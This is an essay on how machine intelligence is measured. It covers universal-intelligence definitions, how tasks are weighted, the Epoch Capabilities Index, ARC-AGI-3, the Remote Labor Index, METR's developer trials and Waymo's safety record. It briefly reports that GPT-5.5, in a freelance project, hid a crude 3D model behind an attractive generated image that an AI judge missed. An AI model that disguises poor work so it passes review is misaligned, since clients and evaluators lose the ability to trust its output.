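Goertzel's original measure and Hibbard's can tell the two systems apart only by testing them on something else. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* proves that no single deterministic environment can serve as a good measure of intelligence. An agent's performance in such an environment is one sequence of actions, so a system that blindly plays back the same sequence earns the same reward. This is a reason to average over several environments even if the weights come from the actual world. But averaging over a known list isn't enough, because developers who know that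 the list has ten kinds of puzzle, and what they are, can build in all ten solutions.

Whether a measure should distinguish between the systems depends on what the measure is for. Someone who expects new kinds of puzzle has a reason to prefer the learner, but someone who only wants these puzzles solved does not.

### Where the weights come from

All these measures require someone to decide what counts, and researchers suggest different sources of evidence for that decision. Goertzel (2009), in *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence*, bases a definition on embodied social interaction, hoping to avoid both "excessive mathematical generality" and "excessive anthropomorphism". Goertzel and Monroe, in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, argue that any real system with limited resources will partly reflect the tasks and environments in which it was created. That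 is plausible, but it doesn't supply a common set of weights. If each system's weights came from its own origins, an octopus and a chess program would each be judged on the tasks and environments that shaped it.

Chollet chooses tasks that matter to humans because he thinks these are the only tasks people can meaningfully assess at present. He calls the task values subjective. He also wants tests to assume only the knowledge that humans seem to be born with, so that comparisons between people and machines are fair. His list of this knowledge follows a theory from developmental psychology and covers basic ideas about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and geometry. Psychologists are still uncertain about the exact list, but they can study it.

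Market prices are another possible source of valuations. Yudkowsky objects that using them just "palms off the problem of valuation on hedge funds", and that a society with stupid hedge funds ends up with stupid valuations. Prices are also hard to use for judging the intelligence of the economy that sets them.

A fourth approach is to generate the weights by simulated evolution. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (2012) describes the *Darwin-Wallace distribution*, which starts with random environments and random agents, weighted by a universal prior, and then updates both from one generation to the next. The aim is to test agents among others of similar intelligence, since an environment is hardly social if its other inhabitants have no intelligence. This fills the environments with competent rivals, which Hibbard's programs probably lack. But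 the first generation still depends on a choice of reference machines, and the evolved population may not resemble ours.

A measure that lets agents choose their own goals still needs weights. Yudkowsky wants to compare minds with different preferences, and to infer those preferences by watching what the minds do. But any outcome is perfect for an agent that wanted exactly that, so someone could say that a lottery wanted to draw 6-39-45-46-48-36 and succeeded completely. To rule this out, Yudkowsky suggests a prior that gives simple desires more weight than complicated ones. This again favors simplicity, but in goals instead of environments.

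Evidence is better at showing how common a situation is than how much it matters. A driver might spend one second in 1,000 hours on an emergency stop. If the score were weighted by time, that stop would make up one part in 3.6 million of it, but anyone choosing a driver would give it far more weight. Records can show how rare such stops are, but how much worse a collision is than a late arrival is a value judgement.

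### Whether relative measures are arbitrary

Majumdar concludes that no notion of artificial general intelligence is independent of a distribution of tasks. In the proof, an agent does better at one task than at another, and the pass mark is set between its two scores. The agent passes if the first task has all the weight and fails if the second does. A related theorem shows that an agent's lowest average across all distributions over a finite set of tasks is its score on its worst task. Requiring a high average under every distribution therefore means requiring success at every task.

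Both proofs rely on distributions that contain only one task, which few people would accept as a test of general ability. They show that generality is relative to a distribution of tasks, but not that one distribution is as good as another. A price index is similarly relative to a basket of goods. Statisticians survey what households buy to set the weights, and an index that gave bread ten times its share of spending would mismeasure the cost of living. Weights for an intelligence measure can be wrong in the same way, provided the tester says what they are meant to represent.

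Majumdar allows for this by permitting claims about a restricted class of distributions, which may be enough for a comparison. In the first section's example, the learner outranks the specialist whenever environment A has less than two thirds of the weight. If evidence puts A's share between 30% and 50%, the learner ranks first, although the specialist's score could be anything from 0.425 to 0.575. If the evidence only narrows A's share to between 60% and 75%, the ranking is unknown.

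Majumdar's result about tiny changes in the distribution is also narrower than it sounds, because the proof covers only changes larger than the failure rate the definition allows. If a system may fail 5% of tasks and currently fails 1%, at least 4% of the weight has to move to tasks it fails before its failure rate exceeds the limit. Only a system already at the limit is vulnerable to arbitrarily small changes.

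### When the world changes

Shifts much larger than 4% are common in practice. An office program might score 0.9 at writing letters and 0.4 at answering customers' questions. If letters are 80% of the work and questions are the rest, its average is 0.80. If letters fall to 30%, its average falls to 0.55, although the program hasn't changed. A tester can keep the old weights to make scores comparable across years, or update them to make the scores more relevant to the present.

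Choosing weights is harder when the agent itself causes the change. Goertzel's formula deals with part of this, because an environment includes its responses to the agent's actions. If a robot clears furniture out of its way and then moves faster, the robot's V rises. But ν and γ are fixed in advance, so they can't reflect how the agent changes which tasks people need done.

Suppose the office program becomes so good at letters that the staff need help only with customers' questions. If the weights are updated to reflect this, the program's score falls because of its own success. The office could instead make customers fill in forms that the program can read. Its score would then rise, partly because customers are doing more of the work.

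If the weights describe the world after an agent has changed it, two agents may be scored with different weights. Each could score 0.9 in the world it has created, and the scores wouldn't show which world was better. Using the weights from before either agent arrived makes the comparison fair, but leaves out their changes to the world, which may be their largest effects.

Yudkowsky defines intelligence by how successfully an agent changes the world, which avoids fixing a mix of tasks. He wants to count creative shortcuts, so a chess player who removes the opponent's queen by hand, or shoots the opponent, has still steered the future successfully. The definition ranks every resulting state of the world by the agent's own preferences. However, Yudkowsky accepts that "you can't actually measure optimization power on any real-world problem", and that people can only estimate it.

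## Tests that average over many tasks or environments

Nobody can run an agent in every environment, so a tester can only estimate its average performance. One way is to choose a set of tasks, draw a sample of them, score the agent on each one, and add up the weighted scores.

If a tester draws each task with probability equal to its weight, the plain mean of the scores estimates the weighted average, because tasks with more weight are drawn more often. In the first section's example, environment A has a weight of 1/2, and B and C have 1/4 each. A tester who draws 100 environments with these probabilities will usually measure an average between 0.50 and 0.65 for the specialist. The specialist's true average is 0.575 and the learner's is 0.70, so 100 draws are nearly always enough to rank the two correctly.

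### Random programs as environments

In 2011, Legg and Veness turned universal intelligence into a test whose environments were random programs in BF, a minimal programming language. In every round, the program read the agent's actions and wrote two symbols, an observation and a reward between −100 and 100. The program's first bit determined whether its rewards were negated, so an agent that acted at random averaged 0. Because some programs would never have stopped, Legg and Veness discarded any that took more than 1,000 steps in a round.

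They compared six agents, which finished in this order in trials of 100,000 rounds:

| Rank | Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MC-AIXI | Learns a model of the environment and simulates possible futures, as a rough approximation of AIXI |
| 2 | HLQ(λ) | Like Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
| 3 | Q(λ) | Like Q(0), but also gives credit for a reward to earlier actions |
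| 4 | Q(0) | Keeps a table of the long-term reward it expects from each action after each observation |
| 5 | Freq | Usually picks the action with the best average reward so far, ignoring observations |
| 6 | Random | Acts at random |

Legg and Veness tested every agent except MC-AIXI, which was too slow, on 10,000 random programs. An average over that many programs has a margin of error of at most about two points on the reward scale. They reduced this margin further by running each program twice, with normal and reversed rewards, and by concentrating on the kinds of program where scores varied most.

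The ranking matched their expectations and stayed much the same when they changed the number of symbols or swapped the positions of the reward and the observation. The test could have failed this check, so passing it is some evidence in the test's favor. But BF was the only reference machine they tried, and they had tuned most of the agents for the best score on this test. All six agents were also fairly simple programs, so ranking them sensibly is weak evidence that the test would sensibly rank people or language models.

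### The anytime test and a comparison with people

In an older test, from 1998, José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado asked people to continue sequences of symbols whose complexity the researchers had calculated. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (Halmes, 2013) reports that the scores were closely related to IQ. This is encouraging, but IQ tests contain similar problems, so some agreement was likely. The calculations also took a lot of computing, since finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program meant running more than two trillion programs. And predicting symbols doesn't require exploration, which Legg and Veness considered an important part of intelligence.

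The *anytime test*, which Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed in 2010, does require exploration. They intended it to work for any agent, whether person, animal or machine, fast or slow. The test begins with simple environments and little time in each. It moves to more complex ones when the agent does well and to simpler ones when it does badly. The tester can stop at any point and get a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs.

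In 2011 Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues used a simplified test of this kind to compare people with Q-learning, the method behind three of Legg and Veness's agents. People did no better than Q-learning. The environments had only three, six or nine states, with random connections between them, and a reward and a punishment moved from state to state along a fixed random path. The researchers estimated each environment's complexity by compressing a description of it with gzip, a file-compression program.

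Few would conclude from this result that people are no more intelligent than a small table of numbers. Legg and Veness suspected that the choice of environments explained it, because algorithms are well suited to simple random patterns and people aren't. They also thought the test had moved far from universal intelligence, since it no longer drew environments from all possible programs. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the simplified test than against the definition. Legg and Hutter had already suggested that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

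Researchers gained confidence in the BF test because it ranked agents as they expected. When another test gave people and Q-learning similar scores, they looked for a fault in its environments. If researchers judge a test by whether it agrees with their prior opinions about who is intelligent, the test can't do much to correct those opinions.

Published rankings of current language models come mostly from tests made of tasks that people wrote, rather than random programs. Cost is one obstacle to using random programs. Running 10,000 programs for 100,000 rounds each takes a billion responses. This is easy for Q-learning, but at a tenth of a cent per response, it would cost a million dollars for a language model.

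### Benchmark suites and their weights

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and a suite combines several benchmarks. For example, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists nine benchmarks in the firm's Intelligence Index, including tests of scientific programming, banking tasks and graduate-level science questions. Any such index is a weighted average, or close to one. Leaving a benchmark out gives it a weight of zero, and adding a second benchmark on a subject gives that subject more weight.

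The people who build test suites rarely explain why they chose their weights. An exception is GDPx, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which covers eleven fields, such as chip design, law and biology, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. Kan, Megalaa and Patel explain in *GDPx* (2026) that they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors rather than from the whole economy. Others can check this forecast as the revenue comes in. But even if it is right, it shows only where AI makes money, not how general a model's abilities are.

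Two carefully built test suites can produce different rankings of the same models. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, while Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put GPT-6 Astra five points behind. The two evaluations averaged over different tasks, so their results could differ without an error in either.

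Average scores also depend on how evaluators treat refusals. Claude Fable 5, an earlier version, sometimes refused tasks that triggered its safeguards, and evaluators could either count a refusal as a failure or pass the task to an older model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis passed roughly 8% of tasks to the older model. If every task counted equally, marking those as failures could have lowered the score by up to eight points, more than the later gap between Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

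### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index combines benchmarks without anyone setting their weights by hand. It uses 41 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the original method. The approach comes from educational testing, where statisticians have to compare pupils who sat different exams. Each model has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* relates them by this formula:

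expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Two of the benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, both have a difficulty of 145.4 but very different slopes:

| Capability of the model | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
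|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 169 | 87% | 99.3% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

The method estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by looking for values that fit the published scores. Models rank higher for doing well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it. The two estimates depend on each other, much as in chess ratings, where beating a strong player counts for more and strong players are those who beat others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that the method can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, provided that other models' results connect them.

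Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. Later that month, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2.

In September GPT-6 Astra's score had been 166. Epoch AI repeats the whole calculation as new results arrive, and *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new statistical method intended to estimate uncertainty better. Either the new results or the new method could change a model's score when the model hasn't changed. A universal intelligence score depends only on the agent and the reference machine, so other agents' results don't affect it.

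The index still weights benchmarks, but the weights come from the statistics. A benchmark most influences a model's index score when its difficulty is close to the model's capability and its slope is steep. For a model that scores 50% on ARC-AGI, one more point of capability raises the expected ARC-AGI score by about five percentage points. For a model with a capability of 174, it raises the expected score by only about a twentieth of a percentage point, so ARC-AGI hardly helps to estimate that model's capability.

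This calculation doesn't account for how much each task matters. Suppose a benchmark measured a valuable skill that had little to do with the other benchmarks. Its scores would follow general capability only loosely, so the method would treat most of the differences between models' scores on it as noise. That makes sense for estimating what the benchmarks have in common, but it is a poor rule for someone who needs that skill.

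### Whether one number is enough

Summarising a model by a single capability works only if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Psychologists have found this pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. They call the factor common to the tests *g*, or general intelligence.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in 39 AI models released between 2019 and 2025. Only 19 had scores on all five of the main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Krakauer used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between models. This sum captured 90% of the variation, compared with a typical 40% to 60% in people.

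Some of this arises only because newer models are better at nearly everything. When Krakauer subtracted the score that a typical model of the same date would get, the figure fell to 77%, and a permutation test showed that chance was very unlikely to explain it. An earlier study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found 66% among 591 models. A general factor therefore seems to be real, at least as a statistical pattern, but this doesn't show that a single ability produces it. Most of these models learned from overlapping collections of internet text, which could also make their scores rise together.

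There is less evidence that the factor is weakening. It accounted for 92% of the variation among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven models from the following six months. Krakauer attributes the fall to companies specialising. But seven models is a very small sample, and no group of models showed a second factor that passed the permutation test. The latest group seemed to have one, but it contained only four models.

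Krakauer also argues that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. After he removed the general factor, the remaining correlations between benchmarks averaged −0.24, but arithmetic alone would produce almost the same average. The five benchmarks contribute nearly equally to the general factor, so removing it forces the remainders of the five scores to roughly cancel out. Five quantities that vary equally and always cancel out have an average correlation of −0.25. The correlations for individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still rise together, with a correlation of 0.59, while school arithmetic and graduate-level science move in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.80.

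### A ranking that depends on the weights

If models differ a lot in general capability, most reasonable weights will rank them the same way. The best models are close together, so smaller differences between their abilities can decide which comes first. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives separate scores for September 2026:

| | All benchmarks | Software engineering only |
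|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

Suppose a company that mostly writes software weights the software score by w and the overall score by 1 − w. GPT-6 Astra then gets 166 − 2w and Claude Fable 5.1 gets 164 + 3w. They tie at 165.2 when w is 40%. GPT-6 Astra leads by 165.6 to 164.6 when w is 20%, and Claude Fable 5.1 leads by 165.8 to 164.8 when w is 60%.

The exact tipping point is only a rough estimate. The overall score already includes software benchmarks, so the 40% adds to the weight they already have, and the calculation treats a point on one scale as equal to a point on the other. Every score also has a margin of error. But the reversal itself depends only on the published scores and a preference many companies would find reasonable.

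### What ARC-AGI holds constant

Chollet devised the ARC-AGI series of tests to avoid rewarding built-in knowledge. The first two versions are visual puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, is a set of turn-based games without instructions. The agent has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan its moves. This is close to Legg and Hutter's agent in an unknown environment, except that people design the games instead of drawing programs at random.

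The designers use games that draw only on basic knowledge that people seem to share, so facts and language shouldn't help. They also test every game on people, who can solve all of them, so a model can't fail because a game is impossible. But the designers can't control how much a model practiced on similar games during training.

A model's score also depends heavily on its memory. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the series, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where the model carries forward only the notes it selects. It scored 99.9% with a provider adapter, software that preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that two similar settings had already tripled the score of the older GPT-5.6 Sol. By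 December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with an adapter, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

Under the averaging definition, the two scores belong to different agents, because a model that loses its earlier reasoning has less history to act on. The higher score is probably a better guide to what GPT-6 Astra can do in products that preserve its reasoning, but it is a poor basis for comparing GPT-6 Astra with models that had no adapter. MindStudio, an AI software company, raised this objection about OpenAI's own chart.

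GPT-6 Astra was also efficient, needing fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Under the standard arrangement, the test cost about $26,000 at the highest reasoning setting. It cost about $48,000 at the medium setting, where the model made more moves and scored only 38.6%. The model would therefore do better on a measure that divides success by resources when it reasons longest about each move.

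ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. A set of games can show that a model falls short of this definition, but a perfect score on them doesn't show that the model meets it. MindStudio reports that ARC Prize warned against treating the result as proof of general intelligence.

### Training on similar tasks

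Developers can raise a score by training a model on the benchmark's questions or on similar ones. Keeping the questions secret prevents only the first. In the ARC Prize contest, the winning score on secret ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026, as Faisal reports. The systems couldn't have memorised the answers, but the entrants knew the format and could build their systems around it. Their success is good evidence of how well the systems solve puzzles of this type, but little evidence of what else they could learn.

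Changing a test's format helps for a while. ARC-AGI-3 looked nothing like its predecessors, yet a general-purpose model almost completely solved it within six months. Memorised answers can't easily explain that result, but practice on similar games might explain part of it, since some of the games are public and companies can make more.

Random generation supplies endless new tasks, but developers can still tailor their agents to the generator. Legg and Veness give the example of a reference machine that resembles Lisp, a programming language built around lists. Environments involving lists would then be common, and the quickest way to raise an agent's score would be to make it good with lists.

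Under the averaging definition, training on similar tasks isn't cheating, because an agent that does better across the chosen distribution is more intelligent, however it got there. Such training is a problem when the benchmark is supposed to represent something wider, as school exams are. A pupil who practises only past papers may get a mark that overstates their knowledge of the subject.

### Benchmarks that become too easy

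A benchmark can't distinguish between models that all get nearly everything right. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. The usual remedy is to write harder tasks. When GDPx came out in November 2026, the best model scored only 12% on it. But replacing tasks also changes what the suite measures, so the same score in different years may reflect quite different abilities.

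Epoch AI designed its method to get around this by linking old benchmarks to new ones. The method has allowed comparisons across several years of models, which no single benchmark could have done. It still needs benchmarks that the best models haven't mastered, and it includes a model only if the model has at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

The index also depends on how Epoch AI records perfect scores. Under the formula, no finite capability gives an expected score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI records a perfect score as 99.9%. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, 99.9% corresponds to a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% would correspond to 22 points. Other benchmarks reduce the effect, but Tim H (2026) criticises this dependence in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The problem is likely to grow as models master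 more of the benchmarks.

### Unrepresentative tasks

Legg and Veness could calculate a margin of error because they drew programs at random from a known distribution. Benchmark writers instead choose tasks they can think of and mark, and suites are built from the benchmarks that exist. Epoch AI's margins of error show how precisely the chosen benchmarks determine its estimate of a model's capability, but not how much that estimate would change with a better choice of benchmarks.

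Auditing benchmarks helps with a narrower problem, which is errors in the tests themselves. Epoch AI has started to review benchmarks that people use to compare the world's leading models, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported eight reviews in October. One benchmark passed, three were flawed and four didn't provide enough information for a verdict. But a benchmark with no errors can still cover the wrong tasks. Krakauer notes that the older benchmarks were designed for models working without tools, although people now use models that can search the web and run code. He compares testing models without tools to testing a literate person without letting them write anything down.

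The choice of tasks can greatly change a model's average score. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests models on 50 professional tax assignments and counts an attempt as a pass only if it meets 95% of the marking criteria. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 9.6% of the time and GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8%, but GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapter. Weighted equally, GPT-6 Astra's two results average 52%, which is not useful for judging its ability at either tax work or games.

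The simplest remedy is to publish separate scores and let people choose their own weights. When Epoch AI launched its index, it planned to let users who disagreed with its selection of benchmarks pick their own. This makes the weights visible and easy to change, but users still have to know which tasks matter to them, and a benchmark has to exist for each one.

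## Tests of success in real work and use

Another way to find out whether a system can do a job is to give it the job, in the real setting or one close to it, and measure the results. This turns the actual-world definition into a test. The tester doesn't have to argue that performance on visual puzzles, for example, predicts skill at tax work. But the tester still has to decide which jobs to try, what counts as success, and how much of the result to credit to the system.

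### Freelance projects

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built a test from work that professionals had already done, most of it for paying clients. Each of the 240 projects has a written brief, the files needed to do the work, and the professional's finished product. The projects include a web game, an animated advertisement, and furniture layouts for a flat. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but the longest took 450 hours.

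The researchers started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and dropped those that didn't suit a standard test. They hired 358 experienced freelancers to supply samples of past work, paying $41 per project on average. They collected 550 projects, rejected more than half, and added some from other sources. The final set covers 23 categories, and all but ten of the projects are secret.

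Three people independently compare the AI's work with the professional's. Each judges whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work and whether it meets the brief at least as well as the professional's does, and the majority decides. The *automation rate* is the share of projects in which the AI's work passes. The researchers first tried detailed marking criteria, but found that a design could meet every criterion and still look unprofessional.

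Judges agreed with each other 94% of the time, partly because the early failures were obvious. A common one was a video far shorter than the client wanted, such as eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work improves.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. In July 2026 Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November 2026, reports rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The best rate rose more than sixteenfold in about a year.

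Some of the rise came from better working conditions. In 2025 some of the agents had a default limit of one hour, and an average attempt cost $2.34. By July 2026 each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, a budget of $50 or $150, and a second AI agent to criticise its drafts. The newer conditions give a better estimate of what a model can do, but the change makes it hard to tell how much of the rise since 2025 came from the models.

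The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an AI judge. It tuned the AI judge on older AI models, and the overall pass rate for those models then matched the human judges' rate. But for GPT-5.5, the AI judge's pass rate was 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from the human judges. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to supply a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it. The 3D model was crude, so GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. A judge could notice this only by opening the 3D file.

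People can miss such things too. The original judges averaged about 11 minutes per verdict, while a client might use a product for years. The automation rate therefore measures whether a client would accept the work, not whether the work later succeeds.

### Why the gaps between models differ

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 and GPT-6 Astra 169. That looks much closer than 41.3% and 20.8%. Chance can't explain the difference on freelance work, because with 240 projects it would usually move each rate by no more than about six points. (It could easily explain the half-point between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which is about one project.)

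The contrast is partly an effect of the scales. Index points aren't percentages, and on a benchmark with a steep slope, five points can double the expected score. The index's formula gives both freelance results if the freelance benchmark has a difficulty of about 176 and a slope of about 0.20, close to ARC-AGI's 0.21. Two results can always be made to fit, so this doesn't confirm the formula, but it shows that the two gaps are compatible. If the fit holds, GPT-6.2 Astra should complete about 41% of the freelance projects, because it roughly ties with Fable 5.2 on the index. If it did much worse, freelance work would probably require something the index doesn't measure.

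Pass-or-fail judging can also turn a small difference in skill into a large difference in results. Suppose a client rejects a ten-part project if any part is wrong, and errors in different parts are independent. A model that gets each part right 91.5% of the time completes 41% of projects, while one that does so 85.5% of the time completes 21%.

However, the size of the gap also depends on the kind of work, as other results from Anthropic's table show:

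| Test | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 41.3% | 21.3% | 20.8% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 51.4% | 42.5% | 41.4% |
| AA-Briefcase (knowledge work), scored with a rubric | 66.1% | 61.2% | 52.0% |
| AA-Briefcase, Elo rating | 1785 | 1800 | 1569 |

Fable 5.2 has twice the automation rate of Opus 5.5 on freelance projects, but on knowledge work it is slightly ahead on one score and slightly behind on the other. No single statement about how much better Fable 5.2 is at "real work" fits all four rows.

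In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index. Judged only by whether they met that standard, those two did no better than the other four. A pass mark can therefore hide a gap between models as well as widen one, depending on where it falls relative to their abilities.

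The poor result may be partly because tasks are defined more clearly in benchmarks than at work. Mazeika and colleagues removed any freelance project whose brief and files didn't contain everything needed, whereas an employee often has to work out what the task is. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's judgement, but it would explain how a model could lead an index of well-defined tasks and still disappoint an employer.

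Even Epoch AI's tasks cover only part of a job. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 almost as good as human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but points out that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

### Trials with software developers

People often use AI as an assistant, so the result depends partly on the person. Researchers can measure the AI's contribution by comparing how the same people perform with and without it.

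In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial of this kind with 16 developers, who worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use it, but the developers believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time, as the programmer Simon Willison noted.

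METR (2025) worried that people would take the trial's result to mean that AI tools weren't capable, although its other research had found that AI systems could complete tasks that take people one to two hours. Both findings can be true, because a developer who has worked on a program for five years knows things about it that an AI tool doesn't, and may lose more time checking the tool's suggestions than the tool saves. The trial measured success in that setting, and a newcomer to the same program might have got a different result.

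In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published these estimates in February:

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten who returned for the new trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

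Both new intervals are consistent with no effect, but METR thinks the estimates are probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, although a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

For example, suppose a developer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI saves 60% of the time on half of them and none on the rest, for an overall saving of 30%. If the developer withholds from the trial 25 of the tasks on which AI helps, the measured saving will be only 20%. As the tools improve, people withhold more tasks and the trial becomes less informative, so METR is changing its design.

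Other kinds of evidence suggest larger effects but are less reliable. In a survey from May 2026, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had increased the value of their work. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

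Kwa (2026) instead started from output at Anthropic, where contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that coding agents must have at least doubled researchers' total output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. Overall, AI probably now speeds up many developers, but the evidence doesn't establish by how much.

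### Driverless miles

Waymo's driverless taxis have a much longer record in actual use. In an analysis that Fortune reported in November 2026, Waymo counted more than 270 million driverless miles up to June of that year and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. This is more direct evidence about driving in the places where the cars operate than any simulation or benchmark could provide.

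Waymo had offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones and that one had tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. The department called this "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere it offered them. Safety problems had already made it halt them in California once that year. California's restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*.

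The crash record and the ban are consistent, because rare situations barely affect an average. Suppose one mile in 10,000 passes through a freeway work zone, where the cars have injury crashes at ten times the human rate, and they have 82% fewer than humans everywhere else. If human drivers are equally safe on every mile, the cars still have 81.9% fewer injury crashes overall.

Waymo says that the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries. If so, a count of injury crashes would have treated them as successful driving. The regulator instead judged that what the cars did could have ended badly. That judgement concerns expected rather than actual success, and it depends on how often such a mistake would lead to a crash, which nobody can learn from a handful of incidents.

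### Choices hidden in the sample

All these tests take averages, the Remote Labor Index over projects, METR's trials over tasks and developers, and Waymo's record over miles. Their weights come from sampling the actual world rather than from the lengths of programs, so people can use evidence to criticise them. But whoever draws the sample makes choices that affect the score, and a single percentage does not show these choices.

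The Remote Labor Index leaves out work that requires contact with a client or a team, such as tutoring and project management. It also leaves out most kinds of writing, because AI could already do many of those projects, so including them would have revealed little. These exclusions could make the score too high or too low as an estimate for the whole market. Suppose writing made up 10% of freelance work, and work with clients and teams made up 30%. Suppose also that Fable 5.2 succeeded at 80% of the writing and did as well on the remaining 60% of the market as it did on the index. Its success rate across the market would be 33% if it failed at all the work with clients and teams, and 48% if it succeeded at half of that work.

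The human standard also depends on a choice by Mazeika and colleagues, who kept only projects that the professional had completed successfully. The humans therefore have a 100% success rate by design. Freelancers sometimes miss deadlines or deliver work that clients reject, so a rate of 41.3% doesn't mean that Fable 5.2 is 41.3% as reliable as a typical freelancer. The model would probably do somewhat better in that comparison.

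The automation rate counts every project equally, whether it cost $50 or $10,000. In the 2025 results, Grok 4 completed 2.1% of the projects and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. But the projects GPT-5 completed were worth $1,180 in total and Grok 4's only $858, so weighting by price reverses their order. The reversal could easily be due to chance, since Grok 4 completed about five projects and GPT-5 about four, but the choice of whether to weight by price remains however many projects the models complete.

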